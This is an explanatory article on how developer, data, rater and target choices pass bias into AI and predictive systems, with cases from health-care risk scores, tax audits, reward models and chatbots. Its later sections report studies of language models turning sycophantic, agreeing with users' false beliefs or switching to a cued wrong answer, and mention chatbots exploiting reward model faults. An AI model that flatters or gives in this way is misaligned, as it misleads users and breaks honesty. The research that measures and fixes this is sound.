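# How AI developers' biases pass into trained systems, and whether fixing visible outputs removes them

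## What bias in an AI system is, how it gets in and how it is fixed

Bias in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a systematic difference in its outputs that its task does not justify. It can come from the system's training text, the people who rated its answers, or choices in its design, often unintentionally. Much current research concerns large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and write by predicting one short piece of text after another.

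Stories about animals are an everyday example. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) gave six leading models the start of a story and asked them to continue it. In the opening, a talking animal (a bear, a cat or one of five others) whose sex isn't stated announces that it must go somewhere. Across 23,800 stories, the models made the animal "he" in 40.6% and "she" in 2.2%, and in nearly all the rest they wrote "it" or repeated the animal's name. People lean the same way, but less. In an earlier survey, readers of *The Pudding*, a data-journalism outlet, continued almost the same opening and made 39.8% of their animals male and 13.4% female. The survey only used a river as the destination, so the fairer comparison is with the models' river stories, where the figures are 31.6% and 2.8%. Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers trained the models toward neutral wording to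 avoid gender bias. If so, it has not worked very well, because across all the stories the models made 95% of the animals that were given a sex male, against about 75% for the readers.

### What counts as bias

Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) distinguish bias from random error, which cancels out over many cases, in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In an invented example, a school has a language model mark essays out of ten. The same essay may get a 6 on Monday and a 7 on Tuesday, but over a few hundred essays no group gains or loses. If an essay that mentions the writer's village scores half a point lower on average than the same essay with "village" changed to "city", however, marking more essays will not even out the difference.

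Accurate information is not biased, even when it is unwelcome. Suppose a teacher asks the same model whether rural pupils get lower exam results, and it correctly answers that, in this invented country, they do. But the model would be biased if that average lowered the mark it gave one pupil's essay, because the mark is supposed to depend on the essay.

So the condition "that its task does not justify" is important, and not every definition includes it. The International Organization for Standardization counts any systematic difference in how a system treats things, people or groups as bias. By that standard, a spelling checker is biased because it treats "teh" differently from "the". Emory and Grossman (2026), in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice*, accept this wider use and show its limits with the example of a loaded die. A gambler who secretly rolls the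 die is cheating, but students whose teacher has told them to roll as many sixes as possible, by any means, can use the same die without cheating anyone. Deciding what a task justifies takes judgement, and people will disagree about it, especially in politics. For this reason, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, refer to a model's political "stances" rather than "bias", which suggests something that needs correcting.

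Inherited bias enters a system through data, ratings or design choices without anyone intending it. Deliberate manipulation is a slant that someone puts into a system on purpose, openly or secretly. Both can produce the same output, so telling them apart usually takes evidence of what people intended, such as written instructions.

### Where a slant can enter

Developers begin with text, most of it from the web. A common source is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that leans heavily toward English. A small, active minority of users writes most of what is on the web. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of how developers build these models, describes these users as disproportionately Western, educated and rich.

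Filters then discard as much as 90% of the raw text as junk, duplicate or offensive. Someone has to decide what counts as offensive, and a crude rule can remove text about a whole group along with the abuse. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined web sentences that at least one filter had flagged. A widely used list of sexual words caught 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned people who are not transgender. Two student annotators would have kept 88.5% of a smaller sample of the flagged sentences. With only two annotators that figure is rough, but it is well above half.

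Developers use what is left to train the base model, a language model that learns only to predict text. It learns which words tend to occur together, including stereotyped associations. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 saved stages of open models and found that stereotyped preferences appear early and then mostly stay. In one small model, they appeared within the first 7% of this training. The developers' choice of sources shifts these preferences somewhat, and so does chance. Across ten training runs that differed only in their random starting point, the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 percentage points, while the overall score varied by about four.

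A base model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Alignment training then makes it helpful, safe and neutral, using examples, human preferences or rewards. First, people or other models write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them. It also learns the writers' choice of subjects and tone. Ceron and colleagues examined the training data for OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They counted about 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one among the example answers, compared with 1.8 in the main body of web text. Only about one example in forty was political.

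Next, raters compare answers and pick the better one. There may be very few raters. Peking University hired 28 annotators for one well-known safety dataset. They may also be mostly men, as in the volunteer project OpenAssistant, where 89.1% of annotators identified as male. Ratings depend on who gives them. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 people rated the same set of answers, and men rated them 18% less toxic than women did. Training on preferences can also introduce a slant that the base model lacks. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) followed a larger OLMo model through its published training stages. The model's lean toward harmless options stayed flat while it trained on example answers and jumped once training on preferences began. A sister model, whose preference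 data ranked reasoning rather than conduct, never developed this lean.

Many developers use raters' choices between answers to train a reward model, whose scores then steer another model's training. If raters happened to choose longer or more flattering answers, the reward model may give higher scores for length and flattery, and the training that follows amplifies this bias, as *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, still found problems with length, flattery and overconfidence in five high-quality reward models. A reward model is also built from a base model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that it keeps some of that model's values. Some developers replace part of the rating with a model that judges answers against a written list of principles, which moves the choice of what to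 favor from the raters to whoever writes the list.

The developer then gives the finished model a system prompt, a set of written instructions placed before every conversation. A company that builds an app on the model can add its own, often without seeing the developer's, and the user usually sees neither. A careless line in either prompt can bias every answer that follows. Where information is placed also matters. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) told six commercial models which group the user belonged to, and the models' descriptions of people showed more bias when that information was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

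Finally, a model can pick up bias from another model's outputs. In distillation, developers train one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), and the student can inherit the teacher's biases. Distillation is common because it is cheap. Stanford's Alpaca, for instance, learned to follow instructions from text that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had produced. In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) describe a wider loop, in which people adopt a model's bias and act on it, and developers train the next model on the resulting records. Hiring experiments support the claim that people adopt the bias. The three researchers infer, plausibly, that it then returns to the training data.

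### Bias in the output and bias inside the model

Expressed bias is bias that researchers can measure in a system's statements or decisions, such as the half point that the village essay loses. Encoded bias is a biased association that researchers can measure in the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes, layer by layer, as it processes a text. It may not show in the output. After a correction, the essay marker might give both versions a 7 while its activations for the village version still resemble those for badly written essays.

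Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that a model tends to come out of alignment training giving the unbiased answer but still holding the biased association. Most of their evidence is about behaviour, though. For example, some models answer direct questions about race well but judge speakers harshly by their dialect, which is still expressed bias, only harder to find. Showing encoded bias requires looking at the model's activations. Yahia and colleagues did this in small models from three families and found that alignment training left the internal patterns behind stereotyped preferences largely in place. Whether an association that no longer affects any output counts as bias is a further question.

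Researchers usually look for a direction inside the model. If a layer held only two numbers for each text, every text would be a point on a sheet of paper, and the city essays might gather at the lower left and the village essays at the upper right. The arrow from the middle of the city group to the middle of the village group is a direction, and moving a point along it makes the layer's representation of that text more "village". Real models hold hundreds or thousands of numbers per layer, but the arithmetic is the same.

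To get the two groups, researchers write pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) used 340 such pairs for gender, swapping "man" for "woman", for example, or "uncle" for "aunt". The direction v is the average activation h over the village sentences minus the average h over the city sentences. *CogBias* (2026) computed such directions at all 80 layers of a model, using 214 to 3,000 pairs for each bias.

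Another way to find a direction is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text, such as village or city, from the activations. The probe multiplies each number in the activations by a learned weight and adds up the results, and a high total means "village". Together, the weights form a direction. Because the probe is fitted to every example and not just the two averages, it can separate the two groups better than v does, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out. Researchers then test the probe on sentences they kept out of its training. If it classifies them accurately, the information is present in the activations in a form that is easy to read, as *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation* (2025) concludes. This doesn't show that the model uses the information when it gives a mark.

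Researchers test whether the direction affects the mark by changing the activations and observing the output. Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs, changing h to h + αv. A positive α makes the essay marker process every essay as if it were more of a village essay, and a negative α as if it were more of a city one. Ablation removes the direction by changing h to h − (h·u)u, where u is v scaled to length one. This sets every text's component along the direction to zero and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. If the village penalty disappears after ablation, the direction affected the mark. If the penalty remains, other parts of the activations also carry the association.

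The direction that best detects a concept may not be the one that best changes it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared the two directions for truthfulness and for sentiment in three models and found that they differed in every case. So when an edit along a probe's direction has little effect, an edit along a different direction might still work.

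### Fixes

Emory and Grossman sort fixes by whether they are applied before, during or after training. Sorting them by what they are meant to change is more useful for working out what bias remains afterwards.

An output fix is a change aimed at the visible behaviour, such as a filter, an instruction or fine-tuning (a short round of extra training) on corrected answers. The school could add a line to the system prompt telling the model to ignore where the pupil lives, or fine-tune it on pairs of village and city essays with equal marks. The test pairs would then probably get equal marks. But an essay that mentions the lambing season and the one bus a day, without using the word "village", might still lose half a point. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) describes fixes applied while a model writes as effective, but as revealing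 little about where in the model the behaviour arises.

A source fix changes what caused the bias, such as the training data, the prediction target or the reward. Suppose the essay marker learned from past marks given by examiners who knew each pupil's school and were hard on the rural ones. The school could have new examiners mark the essays without names and train the model again. This would address the examiners' prejudice but not a link between villages and poor writing that the base model had already learned from the web, so a source fix depends on finding the right source.

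An internal edit changes a model's activations or weights to remove or add a direction that represents one concept. Here the school would remove the village direction whenever the model marks an essay. The lambing-season essay might then get a fair mark too, if the same direction had been affecting its mark. But the edit does harm if the model needs that direction to understand an essay about farming. Some biases also don't lie along a single direction. Fein and colleagues found that a simple linear edit works on some faults of reward models but not on others.

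### Four questions for any case

Cases of bias can be compared by asking where the bias entered, whether anyone intended it, what the developers changed, and what remained afterwards. For the animal stories, the last question is the easiest to answer, because the excess of "he" can be counted. The developers may have trained the models toward neutral wording, but that is a guess, and nothing suggests that anyone wanted fewer female animals. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 made 65.2% of its animals male, compared with 40.2% for the company's older GPT-4o. The bias may therefore have entered during later training, though a different body of base text could also explain the increase.

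## Predictive systems: biased programmers, biased data and a badly chosen target

The extra male animals are hard to trace because a language model goes through many stages of training, any of which could have contributed. Predictive systems are simpler. They take a fixed list of facts about a person and output a number, such as a likely exam score or next year's medical bills, which researchers can later compare with the true figure. This makes it easier to tell whether a bias came from the programmer, the data or the target, which is the quantity the system learns to predict.

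### An experiment with 400 programmers

When an algorithm underrates women or minorities, critics tend to blame either the data or the people who wrote the code, most of whom are men. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) tried to measure how much each contributes. They had about 400 machine-learning engineers each write a program to predict people's maths scores from the biographical facts on a job application. The engineers then applied their programs to 20,000 people not in the training data, producing 8.2 million predictions. The people and their scores came from a survey of adult skills by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, so the researchers could check the predictions against real test results.

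The researchers divided the engineers at random into four groups. The first received representative training data. The second received biased data, made up of real scores from a skewed mix of people. In their registered plan for the experiment, *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Training Data?*, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) call this a "dataset of convenience", whose members fit the stereotype of who is good at maths. If such a dataset leaves out many of the women who are good at maths, a program trained on it will predict scores that are too low for women in general, even though every score in the data is true.

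The third group received the biased data and a short reminder that algorithms can be biased. The fourth received the same data and reminder, plus a plain-language paper on how to correct for an unrepresentative sample, for example by giving more weight to the kinds of people it underrepresents. Within each group, the researchers also varied how much they rewarded accuracy.

They then looked for bias by comparing the predictions with the real scores, and by having each program score pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender, much like the village and city essays. The comparison with real scores can catch bias that the second test misses, such as a program marking people down for jobs that mostly women hold.

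Biased data caused most of the bias. Engineers who had representative data wrote less biased programs, and about a third of the benefit came from their extra effort. They worked more hours and responded more to the rewards, probably because an extra hour achieves more when the data are good.

The engineers' characteristics seemed to matter less. The researchers used an implicit association test to measure how readily the engineers linked gender with careers. They found no evidence that women, members of minorities or engineers with low scores for implicit bias wrote less biased code. But the study could have missed a modest difference, because only 29% of the engineers were women, or roughly 115 people across four groups, and about 5% were Black or Latino. The four-page conference summary also gives few effect sizes beyond the one-third figure, and Cowgill's CV (2026) lists the experiment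 only as a conference paper from 2020.

The reminder made programs more accurate without doing much about bias. To see how that can happen, it helps to split a program's error into two parts. One is the average error, which statisticians call bias, and the other is the variance, or how widely the errors scatter around that average:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

A hypothetical program rates women 6 points too low on average, and its errors scatter around this with a standard deviation of 8 points. Its mean squared error is 36 + 64 = 100. If a reminder makes the engineer more careful and the standard deviation falls to 6 points, the mean squared error drops to 36 + 36 = 72. The program is now more accurate, but it still rates women 6 points too low on average.

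Engineers who understood the technical advice reduced bias, but most didn't understand it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder.

### Errors that programmers share

No group wrote less biased code than the others, but programs by people in the same group tended to make the same mistakes. This was clearest for gender. If one man's program rated a person too high, another man's program was more likely to do so too. VentureBeat, a technology news site, initially misinterpreted the findings but later corrected its headline and text.

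Shared errors matter when a team averages its programs' predictions. If two programs are always wrong by exactly 10 points, too high as often as too low, each has a mean squared error of 100. If their errors are independent, they err in opposite directions half the time, and the errors cancel. The other half of the time, the average is still wrong by 10. The mean squared error of the average is therefore 50.

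Now suppose that the two programs err in the same direction nine times out of ten. Their errors cancel only once in ten, and the mean squared error of the average is 90, so the second program has added very little. In general, if both programs have error variance σ² and their errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

σ²(1 + ρ) / 2

With σ² = 100, this gives 50 when ρ is 0 and 90 when ρ is 0.8, the nine-in-ten case. Cowgill and colleagues found that averaging across demographic groups improved performance for this reason.

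However, averaging can't remove an error that both programs share. If the same skewed sample leads a man's program and a woman's program to predict women's scores 5 points too low, the average of the two predictions will also be 5 points too low. A mixed team therefore still needs better data, even though its predictions are more accurate.

It is less clear why programmers from the same group make similar mistakes, but shared expectations may be part of the reason. Ferman and Finamor (2025) gave applicants for research jobs at an international economic organisation a coding task designed so that a simple error led to an expected result for some and a surprising one for others. Applicants were 20% more likely to notice the error when the result surprised them. If two programmers both expect men to do better at maths, they may both overlook a bug that makes men look better, even if neither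 wants that outcome.

The experiment is a limited guide to the industry. About four in five of the engineers were attending a university bootcamp, where the task was graded homework, though 31% of these had already worked as software engineers for a household-name company. The rest were freelancers with about four years' experience on average. All of them worked on a single task with a table of facts, which is very different from building a chatbot. Their grades or prizes also depended on how accurate they were on a representative group of people, so prejudice would have lowered an engineer's grade or prize. And the researchers had already chosen the target, a maths score, which measures maths ability fairly directly. In most real projects, someone has to choose the target and may choose badly.

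### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

Hospitals and insurers in the United States offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex health needs. The help is expensive, so they use algorithms to decide who should get it. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identifies it as Impact Pro, a product of the health-services company Optum. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year.

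The algorithm used one year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, to produce a risk score for the next year. It did not use race. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified for the program automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling anyone above the 55th percentile.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital with their medical records. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, so they had to be in worse health to get the same help. At the threshold for automatic entry, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes.

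The cause was the developers' choice of target. The algorithm was supposed to find patients with the greatest need for care, but they had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost. Although care usually costs more for sicker patients, the health system spends less on Black patients who are equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year.

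There are several likely reasons. Even with insurance, which everyone in this study had, poorer patients may find it harder to travel to a clinic or take time off work. Black patients also trust the health system less on average, and some doctors treat them differently. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to doctors. Those who saw a Black doctor accepted more of the preventive care on offer.

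An algorithm that predicts costs can be racially biased without any information about race. In a hypothetical example, two patients both have diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease. One sees two specialists and has bills of $12,000. The other can't easily get to the clinic, sees a doctor twice and has bills of $7,000. The algorithm will probably predict, correctly, that the second patient will cost less next year too, so it will rank that patient lower for extra help. If Black patients are more often in the second patient's position, they will get lower scores as a group.

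Whether the algorithm counts as biased depends on the outcome that one checks. Obermeyer and colleagues use this condition for a score without bias:

E[Y | R, white] = E[Y | R, Black]

Here R is the risk score, Y is an outcome and E means the average. Black and white patients with the same score should have the same average outcome. This condition fails when Y is illness but nearly holds when Y is cost. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. A developer who checked only the cost predictions would have found nothing wrong, and making them more accurate would not have helped.

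### What changing the target did

The study's best-known figure is that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients in the automatic-entry group from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation, not from a model with a better target. The researchers swapped healthier white patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. No real algorithm could do this, because it would need to know each patient's race and how ill the patient will turn out to be. The figure measures how large the bias was, and a real fix would achieve less.

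To test real fixes, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data. The models had the same kind of inputs, again without race, and differed only in the target. The researchers tested each model on patients kept out of the training, and the table gives results for the 3% it scored highest.

| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
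|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost raised the share of Black patients from 14.1% to 26.7%. The new model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, which was the program's purpose. The count of chronic conditions reflects need more closely than cost does, though it depends on diagnoses and may miss illnesses in people who rarely see a doctor.

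Optum then repeated the original analysis on its own national data for about 3.7 million people and got the same result. On one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company changed the target to a combination of predicted health and predicted cost, leaving the rest of the model as it was, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

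This fix at the source worked, at least in testing, though about a sixth of the bias remained. Obermeyer and colleagues describe plans to build better health measures into a future version, so the 84% reduction was calculated on past data and doesn't measure a change in who received care. Optum thanked them for the work but called their conclusion "misleading", according to a *Nature* news report that the AI Incident Database reproduces.

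Doctors had not corrected the problem, although they made the final decision for many patients and could see more of each patient's history than the score. Of the patients who joined the program, 19.2% were Black, hardly more than the 18.3% that random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score groups would have raised the Black share to 26.9%. Human review is a common safeguard for algorithms, but here it raised that share much less than a better target could have.

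### The same mistake elsewhere

Many systems predict a stand-in for what their users care about. Police algorithms predict arrests instead of crime, hiring algorithms may predict managers' ratings instead of good work, and reward models for chatbots predict which answers raters prefer.

Tax audits are a close parallel. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race, so Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. They concluded that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. Much of the gap came from audits of people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for workers on low incomes. The IRS's main program for auditing these claimants looks for people who have claimed too much credit.

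Elzayn and colleagues used audits of randomly chosen taxpayers to simulate other targets. A model that targeted excess credits selected Black claimants more often than others, while one that targeted the largest total of unpaid tax selected them less often. The claimants who owed the most tended to have hidden business income and were disproportionately not Black. The second target would also have uncovered more unpaid tax, although each audit would have cost more. The choice of target doesn't fully explain the actual gap, which was larger than differences in excess claims would predict. The researchers suspect that the information available to the IRS, such as records of who has custody of a child, predicts errors less well for some groups.

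A poor target can also make extra data harmful. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) gives the example of two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. That person has probably committed fewer crimes, since it takes fewer to get the same record there, but is more likely to be arrested again. If living in such an area has little effect on whether people commit crimes, adding the neighbourhood to a model will improve its predictions of arrests but make its predictions of crime less accurate.

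Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a more general rule for models in which the extra fact has a linear effect. If, among people who are otherwise alike, the fact correlates positively with the stand-in and negatively with the real outcome, or the reverse, the model predicts the real outcome better without it. The usual advice to give a model all the available data is therefore safe only when the target is good. But developers often can't measure the real outcome, so they have to reason about how the stand-in differs from it.

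A developer who has several targets to choose from can compare them before building anything. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a tool for this called AEquity. Its developers tested it on the health-care case and found that 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, were enough to identify the least biased of the three targets.

Correcting an algorithm for group differences without addressing their cause may leave other bias in place. Hiring algorithms that developers have adjusted for overt discrimination can still favor people who resemble the dominant group, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Algorithms That Adjust for Worker Race, Gender Still Show Biases* (2023). In a field with more men than women, for example, such an algorithm may prefer applicants of either sex who fit masculine stereotypes.

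### Prejudice and mistaken choices

Cowgill and colleagues checked whether the amount of bias depended on who wrote the code, as it should if programmers' prejudice were the main source, and did not find that it did. A badly chosen target produces much the same bias whoever writes the code. Predicting cost was standard across the health industry, including at non-profit hospitals and government agencies. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. PBS reported that Sendhil Mullainathan, one of Obermeyer's co-authors, found it "truly inconceivable" that other companies' algorithms had escaped the problem.

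The two causes need different remedies. Hiring less prejudiced engineers would not have fixed the health-care algorithm, and neither would hiding patients' race, which the developers had already done. Changing the target worked without changing anyone's beliefs. None of the evidence suggests that Optum meant to disadvantage Black patients, so this was inherited bias. The IRS case is slightly different because looking for excess credits was a deliberate policy, but nothing in the study suggests that anyone chose it for its effect on Black taxpayers.

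Even if the mistake was honest, it may have been careless. Researchers had known for at least two decades that the US health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, and comparing the scores with medical records would have revealed the problem. Prejudice may also have contributed at an earlier stage. If a doctor takes a Black patient's pain less seriously and orders fewer tests, the bill is smaller. An unprejudiced programmer can then pass on the doctor's prejudice by training a model to predict bills.

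## Reward models: values inherited from the base model and biases added by tuning

Like the health-care algorithm, a reward model uses a proxy, predicting raters' choices instead of the quality of an answer. Its biases can come from those raters or from the language model that its developers started with. Tuning a chatbot can also bring out a bias that hardly showed before.

### How a reward model works

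Developers usually build a reward model from a copy of an existing language model, either a base model or one that has already had some alignment training. They replace the part that outputs probabilities for the next word with a part that outputs a single number, the reward. The copy starts out with everything else the original learned.

The developers then give it pairs of answers to the same request, together with a rater's choice, and adjust its weights so that the preferred answer tends to score higher. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two rewards, r(A) and r(B), into the probability that a rater prefers answer A:

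P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal rewards give 50%, and an advantage of 1 for A gives 73%.

To tune a chatbot, developers have it answer many requests, score the answers with the reward model and make high-scoring answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A chatbot that pursued the score alone could learn to exploit the reward model's faults, so developers also penalise it for moving away from the model it started as. In theory, the best trade-off between the two is

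tuned probability ∝ base probability × exp(β × reward)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and β sets how strongly the reward counts against the penalty. Real training only approximates this result.

Suppose a base model answers the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" with "Love" 80% of the time and "Freedom" 20%, and the reward model scores "Freedom" 1 point higher. With β at 1, "Love" keeps its weight of 0.80 and "Freedom" gets 0.20 × 2.72 = 0.54, so the tuned model answers "Freedom" about 40% of the time (0.54 / 1.34). The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that raters would choose "Freedom" over "Love" 73% of the time, yet the tuned model still answers "Love" more often. Doubling β would raise "Freedom" to 65%.

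So the chatbot keeps some of the base model's leanings even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. In practice, the reward model also has its own leanings.

### "Freedom" and "Love"

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* compared 10 leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma. The researchers wrote 54 versions of the question above, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They had each reward model score hundreds of one-word answers, taken from dictionaries that psychologists use to study values. Some were "agency" words such as "success" and "freedom", which concern a person's own goals. Others were "communion" words such as "love" and "family", which concern relationships.

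For questions about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing. The averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Among their ten top-scoring answers, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, so they favored agency only relative to the Gemma-based models.

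A reward model's task is to predict raters' choices. An earlier test compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same choices. The Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom". Neither answer is wrong, but the difference counts as bias because the raters' choices can't explain it.

The researchers traced it back to the language models underneath. They looked at the probabilities that a small Llama model and a small Gemma model gave to the same words, and found the same split in both the assistant versions and the base models. They also used the tuning formula in reverse. If model 2 were a tuned version of model 1, the reward that produced it would satisfy

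β × reward = log(probability in model 2) − log(probability in model 1) + a constant

They gave these differences little weight for words that neither model would ever use. The reward that would turn the small Gemma assistant into the Llama one was highest for "Freedom" and second lowest for "Love", above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma assistants, and the gap generally grew with the size of the models.

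Released reward models differ in their training as well as their base models, so the researchers also trained their own from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then persisted. More data reduced it further, but closing it took about 100,000 preference pairs. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned toward communion even more than the Gemma one, and it still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs.

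Another team's reward models still had a clear gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs. That team's method is designed to preserve the original model's ability to write text, and may preserve its values too. The amount of data needed to close the gap therefore probably depends on the training method and the models involved.

In their own training runs, the researchers used models with only two or three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), far fewer than a leading chatbot has. They mostly tested one-word answers and did not use the biased scores to tune a chatbot. The results show that a reward model inherits values from its base model, but not how much this changes a chatbot's advice. Nothing suggests that Meta or Google intended the difference, and a developer who picks a base model for its performance may not know that the choice also affects the reward model's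 values.

### Rewards for agreeing with the user

Raters add their own biases. One of the best known is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's belief even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, measured how often reward models encourage it. They added a wrong suggestion from the user to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with public reward models.

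On roughly 30–40% of the questions, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average. The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. The more answers it wrote, the more often the chosen answer agreed with the user on that 30–40% of questions, and the less often it did on the rest. Selecting for high scores therefore made the chatbot more truthful on most questions but more sycophantic on a large minority.

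The base model also affects the size of the change. If p is the base model's share of agreeing answers, the tuning formula gives

change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of exp(β × reward) over agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. If p is 20%, β is 1 and agreeing has a reward advantage of 1, agreement rises by 20 percentage points, as "Freedom" did above. If p is 1%, it rises by less than 2 points. A mildly biased reward therefore has little effect when the base model already gives correcting answers almost every time.

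Raters may favor agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that shared mistakes matter more when the person who wrote the request also rates the answers, but they haven't tested this.

They propose fixing the problem at its source by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops tuning from increasing agreement is log(m₁/m₀)/β. In the example, this equals 1, which exactly cancels the advantage. Applying the penalty is difficult because developers must detect agreement reliably and know which beliefs are false. The researchers derived the penalty mathematically but did not tune a model with it.

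Correcting a bias in a reward model can also create the opposite bias. Fein and colleagues found that an older reward model favored long answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had selected their training data to avoid this, penalized them. The newer models therefore sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Removing one direction from the activations reduced the length bias and a bias against answers that admit uncertainty. The edit did not fix sycophancy, probably because sycophancy depends on context and is mixed up with signs of real quality. Even a much smaller reward error can spread, as OpenAI found when ChatGPT began to mention goblins.

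### Giving in to a hint, before and after tuning

If raters' preferences fully explained sycophancy, base models would have little reason to show it. A July 2026 study by Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, seemed to confirm this. They gave multiple-choice questions to the base and tuned versions of five open models, then repeated each question with a cue, which is text that points to a wrong option without giving real evidence for it. The cue might be the user's guess, a fake earlier answer from the model or a set of wrongly labelled examples.

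The researchers counted how often a model answered correctly without the cue but chose the cue's wrong option with it. In four of the five families, the base model made between 0.2% and 3.9% as many of these switches as the tuned model. Llama's base model made 11, and its tuned version made about 5,950. In the fifth family, Qwen, the base model switched more often than the tuned one. This may be because Qwen's developers had used earlier tuned models to filter and write some of the base model's training data.

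For OLMo 2, which has public versions from each stage of training, the rate of switching rose from 5.3% to 57.7% when the developers trained it on example answers. They had not yet trained it on preferences between answers, so a reward for agreement can't have caused the jump.

In October, three of the same researchers reported in *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) that most base models can barely answer questions in a chat layout, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns. They therefore seldom have a right answer to abandon. Base models often followed cues when given the questions as plain text. In this fairer comparison, tuning made four of six models less likely to give in and one, OLMo 2, somewhat more likely. The July study had given the base and tuned models identical prompts, so the layout probably explains much of its result.

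The October study also traced the switches to specific attention heads, which are components that carry information from one place in a text to another. In three of the five models tested, resetting eight of these heads to the values they had without the cue reversed 69–92% of the switches across four kinds of cue, while resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%. Copying the base model's weights for the important heads into a tuned model hardly changed how often it switched, which suggests that tuning had not created the mechanism.

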